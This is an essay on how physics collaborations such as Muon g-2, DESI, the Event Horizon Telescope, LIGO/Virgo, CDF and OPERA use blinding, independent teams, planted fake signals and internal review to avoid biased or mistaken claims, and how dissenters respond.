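The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, went to great lengths to hide its result from its own physicists. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Theory predicts the strength of that magnet very precisely, but unknown particles could change it slightly. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found a value that differed from the prediction by about 3.5 sigma. The Fermilab physicists therefore knew that confirming the difference would be exciting and that matching the prediction would be disappointing.

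The experiment stores muons in a magnetic ring and measures how fast their magnetic direction turns. This rate is a frequency, so its measured value depends on the clock. According to *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2025), a separate team chose an offset for the clock and kept it secret until all the analysis was complete. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how three people who are not among its authors set the clock, which normally runs at 40 megahertz, to between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz. That range is about 400 times as wide as the uncertainty of the final result, so the analysts could not guess the answer.

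The collaboration added a second layer of secrecy. Five teams analysed the frequency, using four ways of reconstructing the data. Each team had its own hidden offset in its software, so at first the teams could not tell whether they agreed. After each team had finished and independent reviewers had examined its work, all the teams switched to a common hidden offset and compared their answers.

Fermilab published its first result in April 2021, using 5% of the data it eventually collected (*Diagnostic Systems in the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab*, 2025). The result confirmed Brookhaven's measurement, and the average of the two differed from the prediction at the time by 4.2 sigma (Kim, *Anomalous Spin Precession Frequency Analysis in the Muon g-2 Experiment at Fermilab*, 2024). Fermilab's second result, in August 2023, and its final one, in 2025, agreed with the first.

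By then the prediction had changed. Theorists had based their 2020 estimate partly on data from collisions between electrons and positrons, but newer collision data disagreed with the old. Their 2025 estimate relied on large computer calculations instead, and the final measurement is fully compatible with it. The measured value hardly moved, as one would hope if the experimenters were not steering towards either answer. The disagreement among the collision data remains unresolved, and blinding the experiment could not settle the argument among the theorists.

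Blinding also didn't catch every mistake, since it removes a reason to leave mistakes alone but doesn't find them. While working on the final result, the collaboration found that its two published results needed three corrections. The first allowed for small, slow changes in the detectors' sensitivity, the second accounted for magnetic fields left over from the pulses that steer the muons into the ring, and the third fixed a sign error. All three moved the results in the same direction, and together they shifted the 2023 result by 98 parts per billion, nearly half its uncertainty. The collaboration settled these corrections before it unblinded the last and largest dataset, so it could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree. But the sign error had gone unnoticed despite blinding, five teams and internal review.

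### DESI: a map of a slightly wrong universe

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, aims to measure about 40 million galaxies and quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, which astronomers use to work out how fast the universe expanded at different times. Many teams use the same catalogue, so adding a hidden offset to the results in one team's software would not stop another team from seeing the answer.

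DESI therefore alters the catalogue itself. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team did this for the first data release. The team listed 1,000 random settings for the behaviour of dark energy and picked one at random. It then changed each galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light, which astronomers use to calculate its distance) to match how the universe would have expanded under that setting. The analysts worked with a map that looked realistic but was slightly wrong.

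The alteration must be large enough to hide the answer, but small enough that tests on the altered data also apply to the real data. DESI limited the change in the ruler to 3%, roughly the precision of measurements before DESI. The team then altered simulated catalogues and checked that this did not affect which analysis choices worked best. It also altered the real, already blinded data a second time and again found no problem.

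For the second release, DESI used the same scheme with a new random choice. *Validation of the DESI DR2 Measurements of Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) describes a checklist of ten questions that the analysts had to complete before they could see the real result. For example, they had to show that different parts of the sky gave consistent answers and that the method recovered the right answer from simulations. The largest discrepancy in the simulations, for quasars, was 2.46 sigma, and the team's limit was 3. Some members might reasonably have found this uncomfortably close, but they had to judge it without knowing whether the quasars would support or undermine an exciting result. The team removed the blinding at a collaboration meeting in December 2024, after the analysis had passed the tests and the team had frozen its software, according to *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025).

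Another DESI analysis had to start from data that the team could already see. Cuceu, Herrera-Alcantar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR1 Lyα forest*, studied how hydrogen gas between galaxies absorbs light from quasars. They hid only their final results, by adding random offsets that they later disclosed. One offset was 0.020, slightly more than the uncertainty of the measurement. The other was 0.02 for a quantity with an expected uncertainty of 0.14, so the value they saw was close to the real result. This did no harm, because the analysts did not know how small the offset was.

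The same paper shows how blinding can make an awkward decision easier to trust. The team measured both the geometry of the universe's expansion and the rate at which cosmic structures grow. Simulations did not fully confirm that the method for measuring the growth rate was reliable, so before unblinding, the team decided to leave the growth rate out of its conclusions about cosmology. It still published the value and all the tests. If the team had decided this after unblinding, critics could have suspected it of dropping an unwelcome number.

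### Who decides to unblind, and what can change afterwards?

Unblinding gives internal review a deadline. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020) reports that three internal reviewers had to agree explicitly that the survey's analysis of galaxy clusters was ready before the team could see its result. An objection is easier to defend before unblinding, when nobody can reply that the result looks fine. Colleagues may suspect that a later objection was prompted by the result. The same paper notes that the analysis was not fully blind, because earlier papers had already revealed some of the data.

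The strictest rule after unblinding is to change nothing. The Hyper Suprime-Cam team decided in advance to publish whatever it found, without changing its method (*Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results*, 2023). The rule prevents a team from quietly fixing or abandoning a surprising result. But taken literally, it would also require the team to publish a number it had just discovered to be wrong.

Most of the other examples rely on disclosure. The Dark Energy Survey's 2025 paper reports what the team found during unblinding and any changes it made afterwards. DESI ran more tests after unblinding its second release, for example on whether its assumed model of the universe affected the answer. Once the team could see the real data, one sample of galaxies fit the model badly, with only about a 1% chance of so poor a fit. The team reported this and explained that it used that sample only in combination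 with another, and that it had already tested whether the two were compatible as part of the checklist.

In the Muon g-2 data, one period stood out from the rest. Aguillard and colleagues report that a thorough investigation found no fault in the experiment, so the collaboration kept the data. It also stated that including them shifted the result by 24 parts per billion, which lets readers who distrust that period judge how much it matters. Analysts who find a mistake after unblinding could similarly correct it, report the result before and after the correction, and say when they found the mistake.

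Some teams also record the unblinding. *H0LiCOW V. New COSMOGRAIL time delays of HE0435-1223* (2016) used the delays between several images of the same quasar to measure the Hubble constant. The team kept its analysis blind for another two weeks and then unblinded it in a teleconference at 6am Universal Time on 16 June 2016. One participant recorded the call and told the others only at the end. A recording makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they had expected the result all along, though it can't show that the analysis is right.

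### Keeping teams apart

Blinding doesn't work well when the result is a picture, because people need to look at a picture to judge it. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration faced this problem with M87*, the black hole in its first image. Its telescopes recorded only a small part of the information needed for a picture, so software had to fill in the rest, and many images could fit the data. Physicists expected a ring. If one group had produced a ring early on, the others might have adjusted their settings until they saw one too.

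The collaboration therefore split the work among four groups, which did not see each other's images until they had made their own. All four produced a ring that was brighter in the south. The collaboration also varied its starting assumptions and reconstruction methods to check that neither was forcing a ring to appear. Galison and colleagues point out that this caution may have led the collaboration to leave out real but fainter features outside the ring, because it concentrated on what every method could reproduce.

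Sgr A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, was harder to image because the gas around it changes within minutes, while the telescopes are still observing. In its 2022 results, the collaboration sorted its reconstructed images into four groups. Three groups, each with thousands of images, showed rings with different bright spots. The fourth had only hundreds of images, which fitted the data but did not show a clear ring. The collaboration published an average image from each group beneath the main picture, with bars showing how much each group contributed to the main picture.

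This showed readers that the ring was the usual outcome but not the only one. The fourth group's small size is not the probability that there is no ring, because the number of images in each group depends on which settings the collaboration tried. The groups also show disagreement between reconstructions, not between members.

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, also gives a theoretical argument for limiting communication. In its model, scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. In each round they test the method they prefer, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs. If everyone is in contact, an early run of bad luck can persuade them all to give up on the new method, and nobody then collects the data that would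 correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some are likely to keep testing it. In the simulations, less connected groups found the better method more often, but took longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), later found that this benefit appears only when the problem is hard, for example when the two methods are almost equally good and the scientists have little data. Zollman's model also assumes that scientists collect new data in every round, whereas the Event Horizon Telescope's four imaging groups all had the same data. The model therefore supports the general idea that early agreement can be harmful, but it doesn't show how long teams should stay apart.

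A more serious problem is that separate teams can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose each of four teams has a 10% chance of getting the wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, all four will be wrong only 1 time in 10,000. But if they all rely on the same calibration, and it has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is at least 5%. Adding a fifth team would hardly help. For example, the five Muon g-2 teams could not have caught the sign error by comparing their answers, because it was in a correction that the collaboration applied to the measured frequency after the teams had done their work.

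Galison and colleagues give an example from astronomy, where different computer simulations agree that dark matter, the invisible matter that holds galaxies together, should be very dense at the centres of galaxies. Observations suggest it isn't. Some researchers think the simulations agree because they all divide space and time into small steps in similar ways, which produces the same error in each. Agreement guarantees a correct answer only if at least one of the methods is already known to be correct, and scientists seldom know this when they most need reassurance.

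Varying what the teams share therefore helps more than adding teams. The Event Horizon Telescope processed its raw data with more than one calibration procedure, so that an oddity in one was less likely to mislead everyone. Astronomers can also answer some questions without the telescope's images. For example, they can work out the mass of Sgr A* from the orbits of the stars around it.

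## How can a collaboration test its own review?

LIGO and Virgo tested their own review with blind injections, fake signals that a few members secretly added to real data. Blinding and separate teams make mistakes less likely, but they don't show how well a collaboration would judge a sensational result. LIGO and Virgo couldn't learn this from experience, because nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave until 2015.

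A LIGO detector has two four-kilometre arms with mirrors at the ends. A passing gravitational wave changes the distance between the mirrors by far less than the width of a proton. LIGO has detectors at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, and Virgo has a similar one near Pisa. The injection team fakes a wave by nudging the mirrors in the pattern that two merging stars or black holes would produce.

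### The first fakes

*Blind Injection*, a 2007 slide deck from the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, describes the first scheme for testing the collaboration's review by secretly adding fake signals to its data. A random draw decided how many fakes there would be, with a 37% chance of none, 37% of one and 18% of two. If members had known that there would be a fake, they could have dismissed the first promising signal. The injections were recorded in a data channel that members not running the test promised not to open. A candidate signal would go from the group that found it to a Detection Committee and then to the whole collaboration. Only then would anyone ask LIGO's director, who held the answer, whether it was fake.

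The team added one of the 2007 fake signals while the ground at Livingston was shaking, in a period that the usual data-quality rules excluded. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the analysts found it anyway, because they also looked for unusually strong candidates in the excluded data.

Another fake signal from that year went unrecorded. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the old data with modern software, which found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. Neither the public lists nor LIGO's own records showed an injection at that time, but an unpublished data channel contained the trace of a badly made fake that somebody had injected at Livingston. The fake went unnoticed for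 18 years because no other detector in the search was running that day and the software of the time needed data from two. Anyone who plants false evidence needs to keep a complete record of it, or it may later be mistaken for real evidence.

### The "Big Dog"

In autumn 2009, LIGO and Virgo agreed to another exercise. Nautilus reports that about five people could add fake signals to the data, and that even many of the top managers would not know whether they had.

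On 16 September 2010, the alert system picked up a strong signal with the rising pitch that physicists expected from a merger. Nine people discussed it on a conference call for about half an hour, then requested that robotic telescopes search the same part of the sky for a flash of light. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so members nicknamed it the Big Dog.

The analysts then estimated how often noise alone would produce something similar. They shifted one detector's data by several seconds relative to the other's and searched for matches again. A real wave reaches both LIGO detectors within a hundredth of a second, so any match in the shifted data must be an accident. After repeating this with many different shifts, they estimated a rate of once every 7,000 years.

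That figure depended on whether the analysts included the candidate itself when they estimated the noise, and neither choice was obviously right. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) explains that in some of the shifted data, the strong candidate in one detector happened to match an ordinary burst of noise in the other. If the candidate was a real wave, it did not belong in an estimate of the noise. But removing it meant assuming it was real, which was what they wanted to prove, and might exaggerate the importance of a large burst of noise in a single detector. Leaving it in gave a rate of once in 7,000 years. A rough extrapolation without it gave a rate about a hundred times lower.

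Alan Weinstein, an editor of the discovery paper, still saw no right answer six years later. In *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (2017), he recommends calculating the rate both ways, so that the best estimate lies somewhere between the two.

There were smaller puzzles too. The signal was much weaker in Virgo, Livingston had recorded a burst of noise nine seconds earlier, and the signal fitted an older model of a merger better than the newest one. But Fairhurst reports in *The Big Dog "GW event"!* that the collaborations found no evidence of a fault in the instruments or a disturbance around them.

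Members also argued about what to claim. Some wanted the paper's title to say "detection", others would accept only "evidence", and some wanted to wait for a second event. They settled on a title that began "Evidence for the Direct Detection".

The Detection Committee checked the work and reported to the members. On 14 March 2011, about 300 of them met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined online. They voted unanimously to submit the paper if the envelope was empty, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*. They had already opened the champagne when Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, took out the envelope he had carried in his pocket for six months and revealed that the Big Dog was a fake.

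The details in the envelope did not match the analysis. The injection team had simulated a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the analysts had found two black holes and placed them in the wrong part of the sky. Within hours the collaborations traced the mismatch to two bugs in the injection software. It used an outdated model of the merger, and a sign error reversed the signal in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right answers.

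Some of the puzzles that had bothered the analysts were therefore real flaws in the test. The analysts had noticed that something did not fit and had approved the paper anyway. The organisers could easily have blamed them for mistakes the organisers themselves had made, so a planted test needs checking as carefully as the work it tests.

### What the exercise tested

The exercise covered every stage from the first alert to a finished paper. Its most useful result was probably agreement on standards. According to Nautilus, it was unclear before 2011 whether any amount of evidence would satisfy everyone. When a real signal arrived in 2015, the collaborations reused the checklist from 2010 and adapted the arrangements for the committee.

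But the exercise tested only whether the collaborations would accept a good signal. The injection team had tried to make the fake look real, so reviewers were right to approve it, and a committee that approved everything would have passed. To test whether reviewers can reject a bad claim, a collaboration would need to give them an apparent discovery containing a mistake they could find. AI labs can similarly plant a flaw in a model to test whether evaluators will notice it.

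One success is also weak evidence, because a review process that worked only one time in 20 could still pass a single test. At 95% confidence, the Big Dog rules out only success rates below 5%.

The Big Dog also shows that a low false-alarm rate does not prove that a signal is a gravitational wave. The analysts were right that the signal was very unlikely to be noise, but it was a test signal added by colleagues. Better statistics could not have distinguished a well-made test signal from a real one, so the analysts needed the envelope to find out which they had.

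### How the possibility of a fake affected people

LIGO physicists Kanner and Weinstein write in their Nautilus article that an analyst may be tempted to "kill" a candidate by looking only for reasons to dismiss it, or to "elevate" it by looking only for reasons to believe it. Weinstein's slides present the choice as one between a Nobel Prize and a good night's sleep.

They argue that the possibility of a fake worked against both temptations. People who thought the detectors were too weak to find anything had to take the signal seriously, and people who badly wanted a discovery had a reason to doubt it. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of two participants, and there was no comparison group that believed every signal was genuine.

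The possibility of a fake may also have made it easier to vote yes, because members knew they might not have to defend the claim in public once the envelope was opened.

The exercise took six months of hard work, and outside astronomers spent telescope time on a signal that did not exist. It was also hard on people's feelings. In LIGO Magazine's *First detection!* (2016), David Shoemaker, who led the detector upgrade, compares blind injections to telling someone crossing the ocean in a small boat that you love them, waiting for a reply, and finding out days or even months later that they were only joking.

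Members also became quick to suspect that a signal was fake. When a very strong signal arrived on 14 September 2015, several people at Livingston assumed it was a blind injection, and there was little excitement at the morning meeting.

By then LIGO had a clearer policy, which its council approved in March 2014. Members would know when fake signals were possible, but not whether anyone had added one. On 14 September no such period had begun, because the equipment was not ready. Mike Landry, a physicist at Hanford, knew he could not ask Jeffrey Kissel of the injection team whether he had planted a fake, so he asked whether they were in a "blind injection phase". Kissel said no, and added that he had made no injection of any kind.

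If the signal had come a little later, after blind injections began, Kissel might have had to keep quiet. The policy provided for blind injections only until the public announcement of a first detection. In early 2016 LIGO's spokesperson, Gabriela González, told him there would probably be no more.

### The procedure for a first detection

The real signal exposed a fault in LIGO's checks. Within 20 seconds of the signal entering the database, automated software labelled it a burst of instrumental noise and rejected it. The software looks for disturbances in other data channels at the same moment, but some of the channels it used were copies of the main signal, so they showed the same disturbance. Analysts found the mistake and removed the label within two and a half hours. Four days earlier, the groups responsible for data quality and analysis had asked for more time to test their systems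 with openly announced fake signals. Such a test might well have revealed the problem.

After this the collaborations followed a written procedure, separate from LIGO's ordinary paper review. The governing bodies of LIGO and Virgo had both approved the procedure, *The Process for Claiming a First Detection* (2015), that same month. It begins before there is any candidate, with checklists, outlines of possible papers and a policy on how much significance a claim requires. These are much easier to agree on when nobody knows whose candidate they will affect.

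The checklists also preserve lessons from old mistakes. In 2003, the only candidate in one LIGO search turned out to be noise from a small plane flying over Hanford. In 2015, reviewers still had to confirm that no aircraft had passed overhead.

Once a candidate appears, the group that found it writes up the evidence. For the 2015 signal GW150914, the LSC-Virgo Data Analysis Council's *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015) is dated 16 October, about a month after the event. If the leadership decides to continue, it appoints a team to write the paper and then formally asks the Detection Committee to examine the claim. LIGO and Virgo give the committee the role of "Devil's Advocate".

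The committee's findings go to all members before they meet to decide. The procedure requires a strong consensus, and any vote must be "overwhelmingly positive". Nobody opens the envelope until the members have decided, so they have to judge the evidence without knowing whether there was a blind injection. In 2015, however, they learned on the first day that there was none.

Six people coordinated the paper, none of whom sat on the Detection Committee. They produced 13 versions and dealt with more than 570 comments or groups of comments. They also polled the members on three questions, including what background noise to show in the graph of the signal's significance.

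### What the Detection Committee found

*Report of the Detection Committee* (Whitcomb 2016) includes the committee's instructions in an appendix. The two spokespersons asked the committee to be "somewhat adversarial" and listed questions that a sceptical scientist might raise, such as whether anybody had checked the software, whether an instrument fault could explain the event, and whether the statistical evidence was strong enough. They set a target date of 18 January 2016 but told the committee to take whatever time it needed. Its role was "purely evaluative", because the wider membership would make the final decision.

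The committee's 15 members answered with a "resounding and unanimous 'yes'". Their report still recorded several weaknesses. Some software reviews finished too late for the committee to evaluate them independently, and some ended without full agreement from the search groups.

The analysis programs PyCBC and GstLAL also used different methods to estimate the false-alarm rate, and nobody had fully reconciled the two methods. PyCBC gave a rate of less than once in 200,000 years, or more than 5.1 sigma. GstLAL gave a probability of about one in 70 billion, or 6.6 sigma.

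PyCBC relied on shifted data, as the analysts had in 2010, and the number of possible shifts limits how rare an accident this method can measure. According to Weinstein's slides, ten days of data can be shifted in steps of a tenth of a second in about 8.6 million ways. Each shift yields another ten days of artificial data, for a total of roughly 240,000 years. If nothing in those data is as strong as the candidate, the analysts can say only that such accidents happen less than about once in 240,000 years. Fong and colleagues explain that GstLAL instead builds a statistical model of the noise and generates artificial candidates from it. This can give estimates for much rarer accidents, but they depend on the model being right.

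The committee advised that the paper rely on the more conservative numbers and on the software the collaborations had used longest. The paper could then go ahead without settling the argument, because either estimate was strong enough to support the claim. This would not have worked if only the less conservative estimate had passed five sigma.

The committee took the agreement between searches as sufficient proof that the software had no major error. But PyCBC and GstLAL were not completely independent, because they compared the same data with the same set of predicted signals. A third search, which assumed very little about a signal's shape, had found the event first. It provided a better check, though it put the event's significance at only about 4.5 sigma.

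The committee also recommended delaying the vote by two to four days, because the next version of the paper would contain new material that neither the committee nor the other members had seen. This short delay at the end of a four-month process gave any remaining doubters a chance to read what they were voting on.

The committee's last important piece of advice was that the paper should mention a second candidate, from 26 December, with a suitable warning because the checks on it were incomplete. Readers would know that LIGO had collected more data and would wonder what they showed. Some members had again argued for waiting for a second event, but according to Nautilus the later candidates largely ended that dispute.

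### Could somebody have faked it?

LIGO had shown that it could fool its own analysts, so the committee had to consider whether somebody had done so without permission. It examined several ways somebody could have done this.

LIGO records more than 30 versions of the main signal at different points on its way through the system. To replace the stored data with a version that contained a fake, a hacker would have had to change them all consistently and erase the evidence at both detectors and at Caltech.

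A hacker could also have moved the mirrors, as an authorised injection does. This should have left traces in other channels, and the investigators found none. They also checked login records, compared the running software with archived copies, and read the code of the most critical program line by line.

Finally, somebody could have hidden a small device in the electronics, where it would alter the signal before any computer recorded it. The report suggests that something as simple as an iPod nano and some clips might have been enough. Staff examined the electronics and the building entry records. At Hanford they also opened individual units, but they had not yet done this at Livingston when the committee reported.

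In September 2015 LIGO also did not keep the logs needed to prove that no unauthorised program had been running on the computers that control the detectors. Such a program could have deleted itself afterwards. LIGO had these logs by the time of the December candidate, and staff had restarted the machines since September, which made a hidden program less likely.

The committee concluded that tampering was possible in principle but "utterly implausible", because it would have needed a conspiracy among experts with very different skills. This argument rests partly on trust, since the report calls these experts "highly trusted colleagues" and they were also the only plausible suspects. Robert Schofield was one of two physicists who had worked at both sites shortly before the signal arrived, and he later realised that both of them would have been prime suspects.

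### Reviewers from inside

The committee was separate from the team that wrote the paper, but it was not independent of the collaborations. All 15 of its members are listed as authors on *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011), which covers the data that contained the Big Dog. Most had spent years on the search for gravitational waves and would share the credit for finding one.

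Some had also worked on the event they were judging. Landry at Hanford and Brian O'Reilly at Livingston helped organise the detector checks on the first day, and both later sat on the committee that decided whether the detectors had been working normally. Stan Whitcomb, the committee's co-chair, told LIGO Magazine that he had been convinced almost as soon as he saw the signal, and that his challenge since had been "to remain skeptical".

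Using insiders was practical because the committee needed people who understood the detectors and could examine confidential data. The procedure also calls for some overlap between the groups involved so that they can share information easily. But these reasons do not explain why all 15 had to be insiders. Two or three physicists from other fields could have joined under a promise of confidentiality and asked why the software reviews had ended without agreement.

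The journal's referees were outsiders, but they reviewed the paper after the members had made their decision. One referee called it perhaps the most enjoyable paper they had ever read. Tougher outside scrutiny came after publication, when other scientists did their own analyses using LIGO's public data. *A Response to "On the time lags of the LIGO signals"* answers one such challenge, arguing that a standard mathematical step could have produced misleading patterns in the critics' graphs.

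Later detections make it very unlikely that the committee was wrong about GW150914. Its record is still hard to interpret, because in both 2011 and 2016 the evidence was strong and the committee was right to approve the claim. Neither case shows whether 15 insiders would have rejected weak evidence for a discovery that their colleagues had wanted for decades.

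## What happens when members refuse to sign?

LIGO and Virgo's members were unanimous about the Big Dog, but collaborations sometimes publish a paper that many members doubt. Ordinary members cannot block publication, so those who lose the argument can usually do little in public except take their names off the author list.

A physicist who refuses to sign loses only one line in a long list of publications and seldom risks their job, because they usually work for a university and not the collaboration. Readers can notice the refusal, at least in principle, since the list of names is at the front of the paper. But they can't tell from a missing name whether the person distrusted the data or just disliked the wording.

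### CDF's ghost events

CDF was one of two large experiments at the Tevatron, Fermilab's proton-antiproton collider. Around the end of October 2008, CDF released a paper about muons that seemed to appear in the wrong place.

Most of the muons that CDF studied came from particles that decay almost at once, inside the narrow pipe that carries the beams. In *Study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions*, Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008) started with 743,006 collisions that had each produced a pair of muons. They applied a strict test that only muons from inside the pipe could pass. If known processes had produced all the pairs, 24.4% should have passed, but only 143,743 (19.3%) did. Dividing 143,743 by 0.244 gives about 589,000 ordinary collisions, which leaves about 154,000 others. The paper calls these "ghost" events because earlier measurements had overlooked them.

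Many of the ghost events probably had a dull explanation, such as longer-lived particles that decayed outside the beam pipe. But some contained too many muons. CDF found about four times as many extra muons close to one of the original muons as the usual decays would produce. The paper did not claim a discovery. It described events that its signers were "currently unable to fully explain".

With so many events, statistical error hardly mattered. Members disagreed about systematic error, particularly about whether CDF understood its detector well enough to rule out an ordinary cause.

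CDF's review resembled the procedures at CMS and ATLAS. Each paper had internal reviewers called "godparents", and the collaboration had to "bless" it before release. According to Physics World's *Fermilab 'ghosts' hint at new particles* (2008), members first saw the paper in July, and its authors had to remove some wording about what the events might mean during the review. CDF also tried to keep the analysis secret. Tommaso Dorigo, a CDF member, wrote on Science 2.0 that this failed badly and that some colleagues had put drafts in public areas of the web.

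Even after the interpretation was removed, almost a third of CDF's 600 or so members left their names off the paper, including some entire university groups. Mark Lancaster of University College London, who did not sign, told Physics World that the effect was interesting and statistically significant but that the analysis was "a work in progress". Peter Renton said the Oxford group, which also did not sign, wanted CDF to finish studying ordinary explanations before drawing any conclusion. Jacobo Konigsberg, one of CDF's two spokespersons, said it was natural for some people to feel uncomfortable about signing a paper whose results might have an ordinary explanation.

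The interpretation came out within days anyway. In *Phenomenological interpretation of the multi-muon events reported by the CDF collaboration* (2008), seven CDF members, including Giromini and Happacher, proposed three new particles with masses of about 15, 7.3 and 3.6 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). The heaviest would decay into two of the middle ones, each of those into two of the lightest, and each of the lightest into a pair of taus, heavier relatives of the muon. One heavy particle would therefore end up as eight taus, some of which would decay into muons. The seven estimated that such particles could explain about 5% of the ghost events, but admitted they had no idea what would produce the particles.

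They didn't need CDF's permission to use its data because they worked from the graphs in the collaboration's paper. *The Circus Begins*, a blog post from the time, describes a similar arrangement for an earlier anomaly, in which the collaboration signed the data and a much smaller group led by Paolo Giromini signed the interpretation. Readers learn more from separate author lists than from one list with missing names, because they can see who is willing to defend which claim.

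### What later checks found

D0 looked for the same effect the following year. *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region* (Williams, 2009) reports that muons from outside the beam pipe appeared in only 0.40% of D0's events, compared with about 12% in a similar CDF sample. The statistical and systematic errors were 0.26 and 0.53 percentage points, so D0's result was less than one sigma from zero. Dorigo did not think this settled the matter, because D0 was bad at detecting the tracks in question, which do not point back to the collision.

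Outside theorists found another reason for doubt. In *Hunting for CDF Multi-Muon "Ghost" Events at Collider and Fixed-Target Experiments*, Bornhauser and Drees (2010) calculated that if new particles of this kind existed, UA1, an earlier detector at CERN, should have recorded roughly 100 ghost events.

CDF's own follow-up work suggested otherwise. *Improved determination of the sample composition of dimuon events* (2011) estimated the contribution of pions and kaons, two common sources of stray muons, to within 5%, but could not account for all the events. *An additional study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions* (Aaltonen, Álvarez González et al., 2011) put the number of unexplained events with three or more muons at 12,169 ± 1,319, more than nine times the uncertainty.

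They also tested whether the extra muons could be other particles that the detector had misidentified. If so, the two original muons should have flown apart at a wide range of angles, as they do in ordinary collisions, but they were nearly back to back. This did little to support the case for new particles, because Bornhauser and Drees (2012), in *Comment on the Updated CDF "Ghost" Events*, found that decays of light new particles could not reproduce those angles either.

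No other experiment ever confirmed the effect. Dorigo later wrote on Science 2.0 that physicists eventually attributed it to CDF's inability to make "perfect sense of their muon detector signals". This is only the likely cause, and nobody seems to have identified a specific fault.

The members who refused to sign were therefore right that the result was not ready to support a claim of new physics. It is less clear that they were right to want to wait, since the paper claimed only that CDF could not explain what it saw, which was true. CDF's further studies of ordinary explanations took until 2011 and did not resolve the puzzle, so a rule that the collaboration must understand the events before publishing might have prevented CDF from ever publishing them.

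### OPERA's early neutrinos

OPERA, a collaboration of about 160 people in 30 groups, had a detector in the underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. CERN sent it a beam of neutrinos, very light particles that hardly interact with anything, through 730 kilometres of rock. On 23 September 2011, OPERA announced that the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, which would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity.

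OPERA gave a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4. Independent errors partly cancel, so physicists add their squares and take the square root:

√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1

60.7 ÷ 10.1 ≈ 6.0

Physics World's *'Tension' emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that the six-sigma significance of OPERA's result persuaded most members that it was solid enough to publish. The article equates six sigma with a one in a billion chance of a statistical fluke.

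But the 7.4 nanoseconds covered only the sources of error that the analysts had thought of. If an unknown fault had made every neutrino look 60 nanoseconds early, the remaining 0.7 nanoseconds would be less than a tenth of a sigma and would need no explanation. The calculation shows that chance and the known errors are very unlikely to have produced the result, but it doesn't show how likely an unknown fault is.

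OPERA had also blinded its analysis, according to Cartwright (2024) in *Superluminal neutrinos*. The analysts worked with an uncalibrated reference time, and a different team then applied the calibration. The fault was in the equipment that the calibration described, so blinding could not reveal it.

### The vote to release

Members argued about the result in early September, and the discussion became so heated that they put the decision to a vote. Antonio Ereditato, the spokesperson, proposed posting a preprint and presenting the result at seminars, then submitting it to a journal later. A majority agreed. According to Physics World, about 10 senior members out of roughly 170 people then declined to sign.

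The OPERA members who refused to sign wanted several more months for checks. One check was to time the neutrinos' arrival using the electric charge that particles generate in the detector, instead of the light. This would require very precise measurements of the cables. Some members also wanted an independent repeat of the statistical analysis. CERN produced the neutrinos in pulses about 10,000 nanoseconds long, so OPERA could not time them individually and had to match the shape of the pulse at CERN with its shape at the detector.

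Laura Patrizii, who led the Bologna group and did sign, said nobody thought the collaboration was hiding a mistake, but some colleagues would have felt more at ease with the extra checks. By October, an unnamed member claimed that up to half the collaboration opposed sending the paper to a journal immediately. If so, far more members were uneasy than the 10 or so who didn't sign, although posting a preprint and submitting to a journal are different decisions.

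OPERA then did some of the checks. CERN sent much shorter pulses, lasting only 3 nanoseconds, so OPERA could match individual neutrinos to their pulse. The 20 neutrinos it recorded were still about 60 nanoseconds early. Groups other than the original team also repeated the statistical analysis. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and had refused to sign in September, now signed. Reich's *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* quotes her as saying, "We gained much more confidence." She still wanted somebody to check the timing with another part of the detector.

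The result she and others signed in November was just as wrong as the one they had refused to sign in September. The checks were sensible, but they tested parts of the experiment that were working.

### A fibre and a clock

OPERA found the fault in December 2011, when it remeasured its timing equipment. Satellite signals cannot reach the detector deep underground, so an optical fibre about 8 kilometres long carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface. The analysts had to correct for the signal's travel time, which OPERA had measured as 40,995.5 nanoseconds in 2006. The new measurement was 41,068.6 nanoseconds, which is 73.1 nanoseconds longer.

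Strassler, a theoretical physicist who followed the affair on his blog, explains that somebody had not screwed the fibre in all the way. Less light got through, and the electronics of OPERA's main clock took longer to respond to the weaker signal. This put the clock about 73 nanoseconds behind, so it recorded every neutrino as arriving that much too early. When OPERA tightened the connection, the delay returned to 40,994.1 nanoseconds.

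Reich (2012) reports in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* that the clock also ran fast, by 124 nanoseconds per second. This made some neutrinos look later than they were and offset part of the error from the fibre. Together the two faults produced a shift of about 60 nanoseconds. The fibre alone had caused an error ten times as large as the total systematic error OPERA had allowed for.

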